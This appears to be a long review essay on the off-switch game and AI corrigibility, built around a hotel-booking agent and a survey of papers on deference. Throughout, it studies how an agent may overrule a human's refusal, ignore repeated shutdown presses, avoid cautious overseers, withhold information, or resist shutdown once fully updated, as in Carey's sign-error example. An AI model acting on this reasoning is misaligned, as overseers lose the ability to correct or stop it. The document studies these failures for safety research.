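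Neth doesn't think errors at this rate are far-fetched. Robbie might mishear a yes as a no over a bad line, which better equipment could fix. But Harriet might also lie about what she wants, deceive herself about it, or misstate it for strategic reasons. Designers could try to make the agent ignore these possibilities, but Neth objects that training may not allow it. He adds that an agent that ruled out misleading signals would be much worse at many useful tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

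The 1.2% figure depends on Harriet being as likely to get an important decision wrong as a trivial one. Suppose instead that she is noisily rational with a β of 5. Averaged over the range from −10 to 90, she then answers wrongly 6.3% of the time, about five times Neth's limit. But most of those mistakes concern bookings that hardly matter to her. Deferring is worth about 40.19 and booking without asking is worth 40, so Robbie still asks. Neth's main point still holds, because a more confident Robbie would not ask this Harriet either. But whether an agent defers depends on how much the person loses when she is wrong, as well as on how often she is wrong.

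Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the two kinds of mistake to have different probabilities. They treat a person who errs as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function, so the game is no longer purely cooperative. Write r₊ for the probability that she answers correctly when the proposal is good, and r₋ for the same probability when it is bad. Deferring is then worth r₊ × G − (1 − r₋) × L, and it beats acting when:

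r₋ × L > (1 − r₊) × G

The left side is the loss that her correct refusals avoid, and the right side is the gain that her mistaken refusals forgo. Her mistaken approvals appear on neither side, because an agent acting alone would have gone ahead anyway. An agent that leans towards acting therefore has a reason to consult someone who approves too readily and to bypass someone who refuses too readily. With the confident range, Robbie would consult a Harriet who approves half of the bad hotels, provided she never refuses a good one. If she catches every bad hotel but refuses 2% of the good ones, Robbie books without asking her. Such an agent may find an overseer chosen for her caution the least worth asking.

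Wängberg and colleagues go too far in concluding that five numbers determine the agent's choice for any belief and any pattern of mistakes: the probability that the action is good, its average gain and average loss, and the two reliabilities. Multiplying r₊ by the average gain is correct only if Harriet's chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how good the proposal is, and the same goes for bad proposals. When Harriet is noisily rational with a β of 5, deferring comes out 1.2 worse than booking under the formula, but 0.19 better when calculated directly. The formula understates the case for deferring to people who are more careful when more is at stake.

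### Listening and then overruling

The second range also shows that an agent can have reason to hear a human's answer without having reason to defer to it. Suppose Harriet gives a misleading answer 2% of the time. Deferring is then worth 0.98 × 40.5 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 39.68, less than the 40 from booking outright. But Robbie still satisfies every condition of Good's theorem, so it can't expect to lose by hearing her answer before it chooses.

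Suppose Robbie asks Harriet, keeps the option of ignoring her reply, and she refuses. The probability that she would like the hotel but refuses is 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, and the probability that she would not like it and refuses is 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098. By Bayes' rule, Robbie is now about 84% sure that she doesn't want the room. But the booking is worth 45 on average if she does want it, and lowers her utility by only 5 if she doesn't. The expected utility of booking against her word is 0.155 × 45 − 0.845 × 5, or about 2.8, so Robbie books.

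Since the agent would book after either answer, hearing her is worth exactly 40, the same as not asking. Deferring is worth less because the agent could no longer overrule her. An agent built to value information therefore has a standing reason to listen to people, but whether it also does what they say depends on its prior. Neth calls this "cold comfort".

An anonymous referee objected that an agent should not defer to someone whose answers it has reason to distrust. Neth accepts that Robbie is rational given its own beliefs, and that its choice looks acceptable from outside if its prior is reasonable, but he is concerned about unreasonable priors. The appeal of the off-switch game was that designers would not have to write down the right utility function, because an uncertain agent would let people correct it. If people can err, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably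 just as hard. In the hotel case, with Harriet's error rate fixed at 2%, Robbie accepts her refusal if its prior ranged from −40 to 60 and overrules it if its prior ranged from −10 to 90.

Neth applies this to an example of Russell's, in which a machine considers a plan that would stop climate change but turn the sky permanently orange. If the machine is confident that people would accept the plan but is not certain it would read their answer correctly, it may go ahead without asking.

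To apply the threshold, suppose such a machine gives a 99% chance that the plan is worth 50 to people and a 1% chance that it is worth −5,000. G is then 49.5 and L is 50, so the machine wouldn't act alone, and it would defer even to people who err almost half the time. If it instead values the bad outcome at −50, L falls to 0.5, and the machine acts without asking once it thinks that people err more than 1% of the time. High stakes therefore lead an agent to ask only if it recognises how high they are for the people concerned, which is itself a belief about their values.

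### The autonomy advantage

In the examples so far, Harriet answers a single question. An agent that works for her for years can compare each instruction with all the earlier ones, and may learn her preferences better than any one instruction expresses them.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an assistance game in which a person orders a robot to take some action at each step, and the robot either follows the order or does something else. Her preferences are fixed, and each step is independent of the next. The paper compares a robot that always follows orders with one that estimates her preferences from her orders and does what is best by its estimate. The second robot's expected reward minus the first's is called the autonomy advantage. It can be positive only if the second robot sometimes disobeys, since an obedient robot does exactly as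 well as the orders it receives.

They prove three main results about this quantity:

1. The best possible robot acts on the average of its probability distribution over her preferences, and its autonomy advantage is never negative. (Theorem 1)
2. Any robot whose estimate converges to her true preferences ends up with the largest autonomy advantage possible. In the long run, it follows her orders exactly as often as they are the best orders she could have given. (Theorem 2)
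3. The best possible robot always obeys if and only if she is rational. (Theorem 3)

Suppose Harriet prefers either quiet or central hotels, Robbie starts with even odds, and her orders match her preference 80% of the time. Each order for a quiet hotel multiplies the odds that she prefers quiet ones by four, and each order for a central hotel divides them by four. Robbie follows the first order. If the first two orders are for quiet hotels and the third is for a central one, the odds still favour quiet by four to one, so the ideal Robbie books a quiet hotel against her instruction. Eventually it books the right kind every time while obeying only 80% of her orders, whereas a Robbie that always obeyed would book the wrong kind 20% of the time. If Harriet never erred, her first order would reveal her preference, and Robbie would gain nothing by disobeying.

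In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that the person cared about, the robot started out largely obedient and disobeyed more as it learned. The less rational the person was, the more the robot eventually gained from its autonomy, but the gain took longer to build up because her orders were poorer evidence of her preferences. A robot that assumed she had whichever preferences made her orders most probable, with no prior, followed her first order whenever any robot learning from her orders would have.

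These theorems assume that the robot's model of the person is right, including that her preferences never change. After twenty orders for quiet hotels, Robbie would need twenty for central ones before it became undecided, so if Harriet changed her mind, it would treat her new orders as mistakes for a long time. Milli and colleagues say a robot's model of human preferences will almost certainly be incorrect, and they find that a robot whose model leaves out features the person cares about can do worse than one that obeys blindly. They recommend that robots should decide intelligently when to obey in the long term, but err on the side of obedience until then. In their example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident.

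A person can also lose her influence over the outcome without making a mistake, if the agent reads her actions too naively. In the block-building game of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, suppose the robot assumes the person places blocks as she would if she were working alone. There are two possible target shapes. Placing the next block at the side is the only good move towards the shape she wants, while for the other shape the side and the top are equally good. If the robot starts with probability b on her shape, a block at the side raises it to 2b / (1 + b). When b is below one-third, the result is still below one-half, and the robot builds the wrong shape. A block on top only strengthens its mistaken belief. She therefore has no move that would correct the robot, though she is fully rational and it is trying to help. A robot that expects her to choose moves that inform it can avoid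 this error, because it reads the block at the side as a deliberate signal.

### What it costs to ask

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) changes three assumptions of the off-switch game: that it lasts one round, that the human is rational, and that her feedback is free. Each change can produce an agent that fails to shut down when told to or that acts without asking.

Suppose an agent has a hundred rounds and two possible actions. It proposes the first action, and the human tells it to shut off. The agent correctly infers that this action is bad, but the other may be good, and the agent could propose it in the next round if it stayed on. So it sits idle for one round instead of shutting off. Freedman and Gleave solve this problem by giving the human a third answer, "wait", so that an instruction to shut off means she sees nothing worth waiting for.

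Longer games also make her task harder, because she may have to approve a plan with many steps and branches. Freedman and Gleave expect her to make more mistakes as plans grow. If she wrongly orders a shutdown 10% of the time and the agent knows this, it may sometimes ignore her. One remedy is to have her approve only small, simple steps, which she can judge accurately. Someone replying to the post doubts that small steps are always easy to judge, since a person who approved each bit that a machine sent over the internet would have no idea what the message did.

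Asking about every step also takes up a great deal of her attention. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would probably never do anything unwelcome, and it would be practically useless. If each question costs c, the condition for deferring becomes:

L − ε × (G + L) > c

Suppose picking up a mug has a 1% chance of being unwelcome, which would mean a loss of 2. L is then 0.02, so if asking causes a loss of 0.1, the question is not worth asking even if the answer is always right. Robbie would still ask about the hotel, where L is 8. An agent that weighs each question this way would do much of what people want from an assistant, but it wouldn't give them the chance to stop it when it considers an action safe.

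Freedman and Gleave suggest that corrigibility may be a matter of degree. When a human refuses, the agents in their examples mostly pause or wait for more information, and are unlikely to take the rejected action. This is reassuring about refusals, but less so about cases where an agent doesn't ask because it thinks it knows the answer.

Delay is riskier when other agents are involved. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents that would each be corrigible alone are still corrigible together. If two rival systems each believe the other may act without consulting anyone, waiting for an answer risks letting the other act first, so both may act without waiting.

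### When the agent knows something that the human does not

Harriet can also reason perfectly and still be wrong because she lacks information. In the original game, she knows everything Robbie knows, along with her own preferences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the human and the agent different information. The human is fully rational, both players receive the same payoff, and asking does not itself reduce it, so any failure to defer must come from the difference in what they know.

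In their File Deletion Game, a person wants an agent to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has a piece of code that works on one of the two versions, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| Her system | Code made for 1.0 | Code made for 2.0 |
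|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the agent always asks. If the human has version 1.0, running unknown code is worth 3 or −5 with equal probability, an average of −1, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, it is worth −1 or 5 with equal probability, an average of 2, so she approves. The code therefore runs only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

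The agent can do better by running code made for version 1.0 without asking and asking only about code made for version 2.0. When asked, the user refuses if she has version 1.0, which avoids the crash, and approves if she has version 2.0. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that no other arrangement does as well. The improvement comes from cases where a user of version 1.0 would have refused code that suited her machine. Her refusal would have been sensible given what she knew, but the agent knew the code was made for version 1.0.

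If the agent could tell her which code it had, she could approve exactly the two good combinations, for a payoff of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, and the agent could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows, or the agent can pass it all on, there is an optimal arrangement in which the agent always defers. They also prove that if the agent knows everything relevant that the human knows, there is one in which it never defers.

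It would be natural to expect a steady progression between these extremes, with the agent deferring more as the human learns more or as the agent learns less. Garber and colleagues show that both expectations can fail. In a variant of the game there are three equally likely versions and two types of code:

| Her system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
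| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose she can see only the first digit of her version number. She refuses on any version beginning with 1, because the code does harm on average, and approves on 2.0. The agent does best by asking about both types of code, for an expected payoff of (3 + 3) / 6 = 1.

If she could see the full number and the agent still asked about both types, she would refuse on 1.0 and approve on 1.1, where the average payoff is slightly positive. Those answers are right for code B and wrong for code A, which is good on 1.0 and bad on 1.1. The agent therefore asks only about code B and runs code A without asking. The expected payoff rises to 8/6, but the agent now asks in only half of all cases, where before it always asked. The extra information made her answers much better for code B and worse for code A.

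The example of a less informed agent is an assistant that fixes bugs in a user's code. The user is either a novice or an expert, and her code has few, some or many bugs, with every combination equally likely. Letting the assistant fix the bugs is worth 2, 3 or 4 to a novice as the number of bugs rises, and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert, because the assistant sometimes introduces new ones. An assistant that can distinguish all three levels asks first when there are few or some bugs, and the novice accepts while the expert refuses. When there are many, it goes ahead, since both users want that. The expected payoff is 11/6, the highest possible. An assistant that can't tell some bugs from many asks only when there are few, which is half as often, and otherwise goes ahead, for an expected payoff of 10/6. If it asked every time, an expert would always refuse, because she couldn't tell when to accept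 the help, and the expected payoff would be only 9/6.

In these examples, a user who knows how the assistant behaves can conclude from being asked that she has few bugs. If the assistant asked more often, she could infer less from each request. Letting the agent send messages as well doesn't reliably restore deference. Garber and colleagues construct games in which an agent that can send no messages always defers, one that can send either of two messages almost never does, and one that can send any of three always defers again. With two messages, the agent can clearly explain two of its three possible observations, so it asks about those and acts alone on the third, which the researchers can make as common as they like.

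More information or more messages never lowers the best payoff the pair can reach, and an agent in these games that acts without asking is doing what is best for the person according to their shared payoff function. Garber and colleagues still give two reasons to care about the lack of deference. Designers need to know when an agent has an incentive to avoid shutdown, whether or not shutdown would be good. The payoff function may also leave out part of what the person wants, so maximising it in a way that reduces her control could harm her. They say it is an open question how often games like theirs arise naturally, and their results describe the best possible play, which real learning systems may never find.

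Garber and colleagues also consider a person who draws no conclusion from being asked and decides on her own information alone, as people often do when they can't coordinate beforehand. The same reversals occur, so they don't depend on her reading requests as signals. But giving her more information can now lower the payoff, because it can make her change answers that happened to fit well with the agent's behaviour. An agent that could choose how much she sees would then have a reason to show her less.

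## When the agent is confident and wrong

Robbie calculates Δ from its own probabilities, but what Harriet gains when it defers depends on what the booking is actually worth to her. If Robbie's beliefs are accurate, Δ matches her gain on average. If its beliefs are inaccurate, Robbie may see no reason to ask in the cases where her answer would help most.

Suppose Robbie believes a hotel booking is worth somewhere between 10 and 90 to Harriet, with every value equally likely. In fact it is worth −30, because she once spent a miserable week at that hotel. Robbie also believes, correctly, that she gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. It expects 50 from booking and 0.99 × 50 = 49.5 from deferring to her, so it books without asking, and Harriet loses 30. If it had asked, she would have refused 99% of the time, and her expected loss would have been 0.01 × 30 = 0.3.

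By Robbie's reckoning Δ is −0.5, so asking looks slightly wasteful. The actual benefit of asking is 29.7. More generally, if an action is really worth u and Harriet allows it with probability π(u), then deferring instead of acting changes her expected utility by:

Actual benefit = −u × (1 − π(u))

Robbie's beliefs don't appear in this expression because they only determine whether Harriet gets to answer. The size of her loss doesn't affect Robbie's choice, since Robbie would still book the hotel if it were worth −3,000 to her.

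Misplaced doubt loses much less than misplaced confidence here. If Robbie thought the booking was worth between −40 and 60 when it was really worth 50, it would ask, and Harriet would wrongly refuse 1% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.5. With an overseer like the toddler in the self-driving car, needless asking would lose far more. If Robbie's range of 10 to 90 is accurate for most bookings, so that asking loses 0.5 on average, but the true value is −30 in a few cases, a designer should want Robbie to always ask once those cases make up more than about one booking in sixty. Robbie can't make this calculation itself, because it gives such cases no probability.

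According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the off-switch result depends on calibrated uncertainty, meaning the agent is right about as often as its probabilities imply. The result degrades if the agent is overconfident. How badly it degrades, and whether the agent can recover, depends on the kind of mistake the agent is making.

### Which mistakes evidence can correct

The mildest mistake is a belief that is too narrow. Robbie gives the truth some probability, but much too little. Each refusal shifts its probabilities the right way, and enough refusals will correct the belief. But an agent this confident often acts without asking, so it gets no refusals. It has to learn from what happens afterwards, such as Harriet's complaints about the room.

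Robbie may instead give the truth a probability of exactly 0, as it does when it rules out every value below 10. Bayes' rule can never raise that probability, since 0 multiplied by anything is 0. Harriet could refuse the hotel a hundred times and Robbie would attribute every refusal to her 1% error rate. It believes that she is as likely to slip when the booking is worth 10 as when it is worth 90, so her refusals would not move its estimate within the range either, and it would still value the booking at 50.

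The list of candidate utility functions may also leave out the true one. Mathematically, this is the same as giving it a probability of 0, but it is harder to fix, because a designer can't raise the probability of a possibility that nobody thought of. Evidence then pushes the agent towards whichever listed candidate fits best, even if none fits well. For example, Robbie might consider only convenience (60% likely) and cost (40%) when Harriet actually cares about sleep. Central hotels are noisy, so she turns down four expensive ones. Robbie thinks that a cost-minded person would refuse an expensive central hotel 80% of the time and a convenience-minded person 20%, so each refusal multiplies the odds on cost by four. After the fourth, it is 99.4% sure that she wants to save money, and it books her the cheapest room in town, even if that room is noisy too.

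Finally, Robbie may have the right candidates but the wrong model of how Harriet behaves. In the earlier example, she takes the bus because taxis make her sick, but Robbie infers that she is cost-minded. One bus ride made it 64% sure of this, and five would make it 99% sure. As with the nightclub, more evidence makes the agent more confident in its error and gives it less reason to ask.

### When the human keeps pressing the switch

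*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that there is some hope even with a confident agent, because an instruction to stop is itself evidence. A person's request to shut down is a credible signal that changes the agent's beliefs, and an agent that cares about respecting human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between heeding the request and evading it. The signal won't move an agent that cares little for human preferences, or one so confused about them that it misunderstands even an emphatic statement. For agents between those cases, the signal's effect depends on how the agent models the person who sends it.

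Say that Robbie is 99.9% sure that its current plan is good for Harriet. She has a switch that tells Robbie to stop, though Robbie can override it. Robbie believes that she presses it 95% of the time when a plan is bad and 5% of the time, by mistake, when a plan is good. A press is therefore 19 times likelier if the plan is bad, and each one multiplies the odds against the plan by 19:

| Presses | Odds that the plan is good | Probability that the plan is good |
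|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 999 to 19 | 98.1% |
| 2 | 999 to 361 | 73.5% |
| 3 | 999 to 6,859 | 12.7% |

If the plan is worth 50 when good and −30 when bad, Robbie should stop once the probability that it is good falls below 37.5%. Robbie therefore ignores the first two presses and obeys the third. Evidence does correct Robbie's overly narrow belief, but Robbie carries on with the plan in the meantime.

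The calculation treats each press as a separate judgement with its own 5% chance of a slip. Robbie might instead think that Harriet's errors have a lasting cause, such as having misread the plan. If there is a 5% chance that she has such a misconception, it would explain any number of presses. Presses after the first would then give Robbie no new evidence, and Robbie would stay about 98% sure however often she pressed.

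This inference has some basis, because someone who has misread a plan will object to it every time. But Harriet would also object every time if she were right, so Robbie can't tell from her persistence whether she is right or has a lasting misconception. Its conclusion depends on how likely it thought each was beforehand. If it had given a lasting misconception a 0.1% chance instead of 5%, repeated presses would have left it at roughly even odds between the two. Harriet would do better to offer a different kind of evidence, such as describing the plan back to Robbie to show that she understands it. That helps only if Robbie's model of her treats a good description as evidence of understanding.

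### A sign error in the reward function

A small programming mistake can give an agent this sort of unshakeable confidence, as Carey (2017) shows with a series of games in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. The games adapt the model that Milli and colleagues used to study obedience, in which the reward function has one parameter, θ, that only the person knows. In Carey's version, the formula for the reward may contain an error, and the agent doesn't know that this is possible.

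In the first game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent's prior over θ is correct. The agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The programmers have a 90% chance of entering this formula correctly and a 10% chance of typing a plus instead of the minus, in which case the agent values the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
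| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty agent values it | 2 | 54 |

The faulty agent prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so the person's recommendation can't change its choice. In 5% of games the agent is faulty and θ is 1, and she loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No outcome in the game is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of games can't offset this loss. Even if she always gives the right recommendation and the sound agent always follows it, the average is −1.05.

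Carey then adds a shutdown button. After the agent has chosen the risky action, but before the loss occurs, the person can order it to shut down, for a payoff of 0. The faulty agent ignores the order because it expects a payoff of 2 or 54 from continuing. The agents in these games assume that the person acts at random less than 1% of the time, but this one still concludes that the order was random, because shutting down would be wrong under either value of θ. The average payoff is still negative whatever the person does, so she would have been better off never switching the agent on.

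Theorem 1 of the off-switch game doesn't apply, because the faulty agent assigns zero probability to the action being bad. Milli and colleagues' theorem that the best possible robot never does worse than an obedient one doesn't apply either. Carey points out that both theorems assume a correct posterior over what the person wants. If the agent's formula is wrong, its posterior is wrong too, and more evidence doesn't correct it.

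The figures are illustrative and don't estimate how often such errors happen. If the bad outcome were worth −29 instead of −50, the game would break even. The agent's incentive to obey is also easy to restore if its designers know which error to worry about. Suppose the faulty agent had assigned a 10% chance to its formula having the wrong sign. Before any order, it would think there was a 5% chance that continuing would be worth −50 to the person. An order to shut down is almost certain in that case and very unlikely in the others, so one order would raise the 5% to more than 90%, and the agent would obey.

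Carey objects that this kind of fix requires the agent to be uncertain about everything that could matter. A wrong prior or discount rate can do the same damage as a wrong sign. Exact Bayesian reasoning over every possible world and utility function is intractable, so programmers will use shortcuts, and those would also have to be free of bugs and misunderstandings. People want a shutdown button for when all other safeguards have failed, but a button that works only when the prior and reward function are free of serious errors works when people are least likely to need it. Carey prefers a small, separately verified shutdown module, discussed below with other designs that don't rely on the agent's uncertainty.

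This seems to me the most damaging argument against the original proposal, though a more modest version could survive it. Uncertainty protects people from the errors that the agent's prior covers, and a broad prior covers more errors than a narrow one.

### Leaving out something the person cares about

Milli and colleagues tested that more modest idea in simulations where the robot's model was wrong. They used the set-up described above, with ten actions and ten features, and drew the person's preferences and the actions' scores at random in each run. The person was noisily rational with a β of 2, and the robot acted on whichever preferences made her orders so far most probable. Some robots tracked fewer features than she cared about, and others tracked extra features that didn't matter to her.

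Robots with extra features were more obedient than robots with the right model, but they still reached the largest possible autonomy advantage. Robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, so they could do worse than blindly obedient robots.

The reason is that a robot of this kind follows an order only if some set of preferences would make the ordered action the best one. If Robbie tracks only price, then of ten hotels only the cheapest and the most expensive can be the best choice, and it will refuse to book the other eight even if Harriet orders it to. Milli and colleagues give an example with two features, in which three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on both. No weighting of the features puts the middle action first, so the robot would refuse to take it even for a person who prefers moderation. Each extra feature gives the robot another way to explain an order.

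An example shows why disobedience hurts in these cases. Suppose Harriet cares only about quiet and Robbie tracks only price. The more expensive of two hotels is quieter on six nights out of ten, so she orders it on those nights and the cheaper one on the other four. Robbie concludes that she mildly prefers expensive hotels and that four of her orders were mistakes. It then books the more expensive hotel every night and is wrong 40% of the time, when following her orders would have been right every time.

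Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a harsher result in 2020, which Skalse and Abate (2024) summarise in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If a reward function depends on only some of the features that matter, then under certain assumptions optimising it can lead to an outcome that is arbitrarily bad according to the true reward function. Milli and colleagues advise designers to err on the side of including too many features. This is good advice, but designers can only add features that they think of.

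Misjudging the person's reliability did less harm, at least for the robot in these simulations. Theorem 5 of Milli and colleagues shows that a robot that acts on the most probable preferences takes the same actions whatever value it assumes for β. The orders reveal only the preferences divided by β, so a wrong β scales the whole estimate without changing which action scores highest.

The ideal robot in their earlier theorems lacks this protection because it combines the orders with a prior. Suppose Robbie starts 90% sure that Harriet prefers quiet hotels, and she orders a central one. If Robbie assumes her orders match her preferences 80% of the time, the odds that she prefers quiet fall from 9:1 to 9:4, and it books a quiet hotel. If it assumes they match 95% of the time, the odds fall to 9:19, and it books a central one. A robot without the prior would book a central hotel either way. Milli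 and colleagues conclude that the "optimal" policy may be the wrong one to use, since it is optimal only if the robot's model is right.

### Testing the model before trusting it

The same simulations suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is bad. If its list of features is adequate, a robot that acts on the preferences it estimates to be most probable should nearly always be willing to follow a person's first order.

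Milli and colleagues therefore had the robot obey its first ten orders unconditionally. For each order, the robot checked whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the first and only one. If it nearly always would have, it switched to acting on its own estimate. Otherwise, it was probably missing a feature that the person cared about, so it stayed obedient. This robot did better than a robot without this check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

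The check depends on a quirk of one estimation method, and Milli and colleagues know of no equally simple test for the ideal robot. It also catches only errors that show up in the first ten orders. If Harriet's first ten trips are all to quiet towns, a Robbie that doesn't track noise will explain every order easily, pass the check, and book the room above the nightclub on the eleventh.

Carey describes a more serious failure. Suppose a fault in the robot's model of the world makes it treat a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person always orders the good one. The robot sees her order the combined action every time, as it predicted, so it passes the check perfectly. When the trial period ends, it chooses the combined action and repeatedly carries out the bad version. If the good action was shutting down, the robot now ignores every instruction to shut down while believing it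 has never disobeyed. The check can't reveal this fault because it tests the model against orders as the robot perceives them.

### How wrong a model of behaviour can be

So far the errors have been large or contrived. In a series of papers, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, computer scientists at Oxford, have studied whether a nearly correct model of human behaviour leads to nearly correct values.

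Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the three most common models of behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning. In one, the person always takes the best action. In another, she is noisily rational. In the third, called maximal causal entropy, she maximises her reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices random. Skalse and Abate consider an algorithm that assumes one of these models and sees unlimited behaviour from a person who doesn't quite fit it. They ask whether the algorithm still identifies her best policy, and whether it ranks all possible policies in the right order.

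The model that assumes people never err is not robust to any mistake. The noisily rational model is much more robust. It identifies the best policy for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best one most often. But it gets the full ranking right only if the person is noisily rational, with any β. In the hotel case, Robbie would correctly learn which hotel Harriet likes most, even if she chose among the others oddly, such as by name. But if her favourite was full, it might not know which one to book instead. Similarly, the maximal causal entropy model gets the full ranking right only if the sole error is in the size of the bonus.

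None of the three tolerates an error in the discount rate or in the assumptions about the effects of a person's actions. The discount rate sets how much less she values a benefit that comes later. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a slightly wrong discount rate would lead to only slightly wrong values, and left the question for later work.

Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a different conclusion in their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the gap between the true and the inferred reward function on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. They prove that no gap below 0.5 can be guaranteed if the assumed discount rate or the assumed effects of actions are wrong by any amount. They call a gap of 0.5 very large.

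For example, if Harriet counts a benefit tomorrow as 99% of the same benefit today, then a gain of 990 today followed by a loss of 1,000 tomorrow has a net value of zero to her, and adding that pair to her utility function would not change anything she does. If Robbie thinks that she counts tomorrow at 98%, he values the same pair at 10. The amounts that cancel for Harriet can be arbitrarily large, so even a tiny error in Robbie's rate can create a false gain that outweighs everything she does care about. The rate is also hard to get right. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, and that people may not discount at a constant rate at all.

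A third theorem in the same paper shows that, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with values, an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred values. I find this less worrying than it sounds. A noisily rational Harriet with a β of 10 chooses a hotel 50.25% of the time if she thinks it is better than the alternative by 0.1, and 49.75% of the time if she thinks it is worse by 0.1. These two Harriets are nearly impossible to tell apart, yet they are complete opposites on Skalse and Abate's scale because it ignores how strongly a person cares. But if Robbie confuses them, Harriet loses only 0.1.

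All these results concern worst-case guarantees, so they don't show that inference usually goes badly wrong. Skalse and Abate say that limiting the possible reward functions might avoid some of the problems, if the true one stays among them. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Even so, Skalse and Abate call their results a serious challenge to using this method to find out what people want, and recommend examining inferred reward functions carefully before relying on them.

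An agent with a slightly wrong model may infer values that are far off without knowing it, which is a worry for deference. As data comes in, the agent grows more confident in the wrong answer, and Δ falls towards 0 or below, just as it would if the agent were right.

### Keeping several models of the person

An agent that tries to learn how people behave as well as what they want can still get their values wrong. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn the model of behaviour from data in a separate step. They also cite Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that if an algorithm learns both how people behave and what they want from a single stream of behaviour, and favours explanations that are simple overall, there will always be degenerate solutions that fit the data but get the values wrong. For example, Harriet would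 make the same bookings if she liked cheap hotels and chose well as she would if she hated cheap hotels and always chose what she hated.

A comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues that the real weakness of assistance games is error in the agent's model of the human's behaviour or in its prior over her values, more than human irrationality. An irrational human does little harm if the agent knows exactly how she is irrational. In reply, a co-author of the post agrees that the problem is severe and calls removing all such errors "categorically impossible", short of fully simulating human minds. The co-author prefers systems that can cope with a wrong model, perhaps by staying uncertain about which model of the human is right.

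The bus rides show how much this can help. After five rides, Robbie's original model gives only a 1.1% probability that Harriet is convenience-minded. Suppose Robbie had instead started with a 5% probability that some other reason, such as travel sickness, makes her take the bus 95% of the time whatever she thinks about money. A thrifty person would take the bus five times in a row only about a third of the time, but someone who gets sick in taxis probably would. The five rides therefore raise the probability of another reason from 5% to about 24%, and Robbie gives a 15% probability that Harriet is convenience-minded instead of 1.1%.

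With the booking still worth either 40 or −50, Robbie would drop the idea under both models if it had to decide alone. But the value of asking her first rises from 0.4 to 6. If asking reduces the value by 1 because she is busy at the conference, Robbie now asks when it otherwise wouldn't have. Robbie doesn't need to know about the travel sickness specifically. It only needs to give some probability from the start to a model in which her bus rides might have nothing to do with money.

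## When the agent has learned all it can

Robbie may be able to find out whether Harriet would like a hotel without asking her, by reading the reviews she wrote after earlier trips or her messages to a friend she travels with. The off-switch game leaves out this possibility, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede. *The Veto Variable* calls deference "hostage to the information architecture" for this reason.

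Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, generalised this point into an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. An agent is fully updated once it has drawn every conclusion about values that the obtainable evidence allows. Yudkowsky argues that such an agent has no further reason to defer, and that an agent that can foresee reaching this state may resist shutdown long beforehand.

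### Finding out before deciding

In Russell's example, the booking is worth anything from −40 to 60 to Harriet. If she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever is at stake, deferring keeps 90% of the expected gain of 18 and lets through 10% of the expected loss of 8, so it is worth 0.9 × 18 − 0.1 × 8 = 15.4. If Robbie could instead read her old reviews and learn for certain what the booking is worth to her, at a cost of c, it would book exactly when the booking is good for her, which is worth 18 − c. Finding out is better than deferring whenever c is below 2.6.

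That 2.6 is the average loss from Harriet's mistakes, 10% of the 26 at stake. If she never erred, even free evidence would be worth no more to Robbie than asking her. Even if the reviews mislead Robbie 4% of the time, finding out is worth 16.96 − c, which is better than deferring if c is below 1.56.

Robbie can also combine the two. It can ask Harriet, accept an approval, and read the reviews only if she refuses. She refuses 42% of the time, and one refusal in seven is a mistake about a good booking. Catching those mistakes adds 1.8, so this policy is worth 17.2 − 0.42 × c. The best choice depends on how much it costs to find out:

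| Cost of finding out | Ask and abide by the answer | Ask, then check any refusal | Find out without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15.4 | 14.7 | 12 |
| 3 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 15 |
| 1 | 15.4 | 16.8 | 17 |

Once the cost falls below about 4.3, Robbie stops treating Harriet's refusals as final. Below about 1.4, it has no reason to ask her. The cost of finding things out is presumably lower for more capable agents, while people go on making mistakes at much the same rate. The incentive to defer may therefore be strongest in agents that are bad at learning about people, which are probably also the easiest to switch off without relying on deference.

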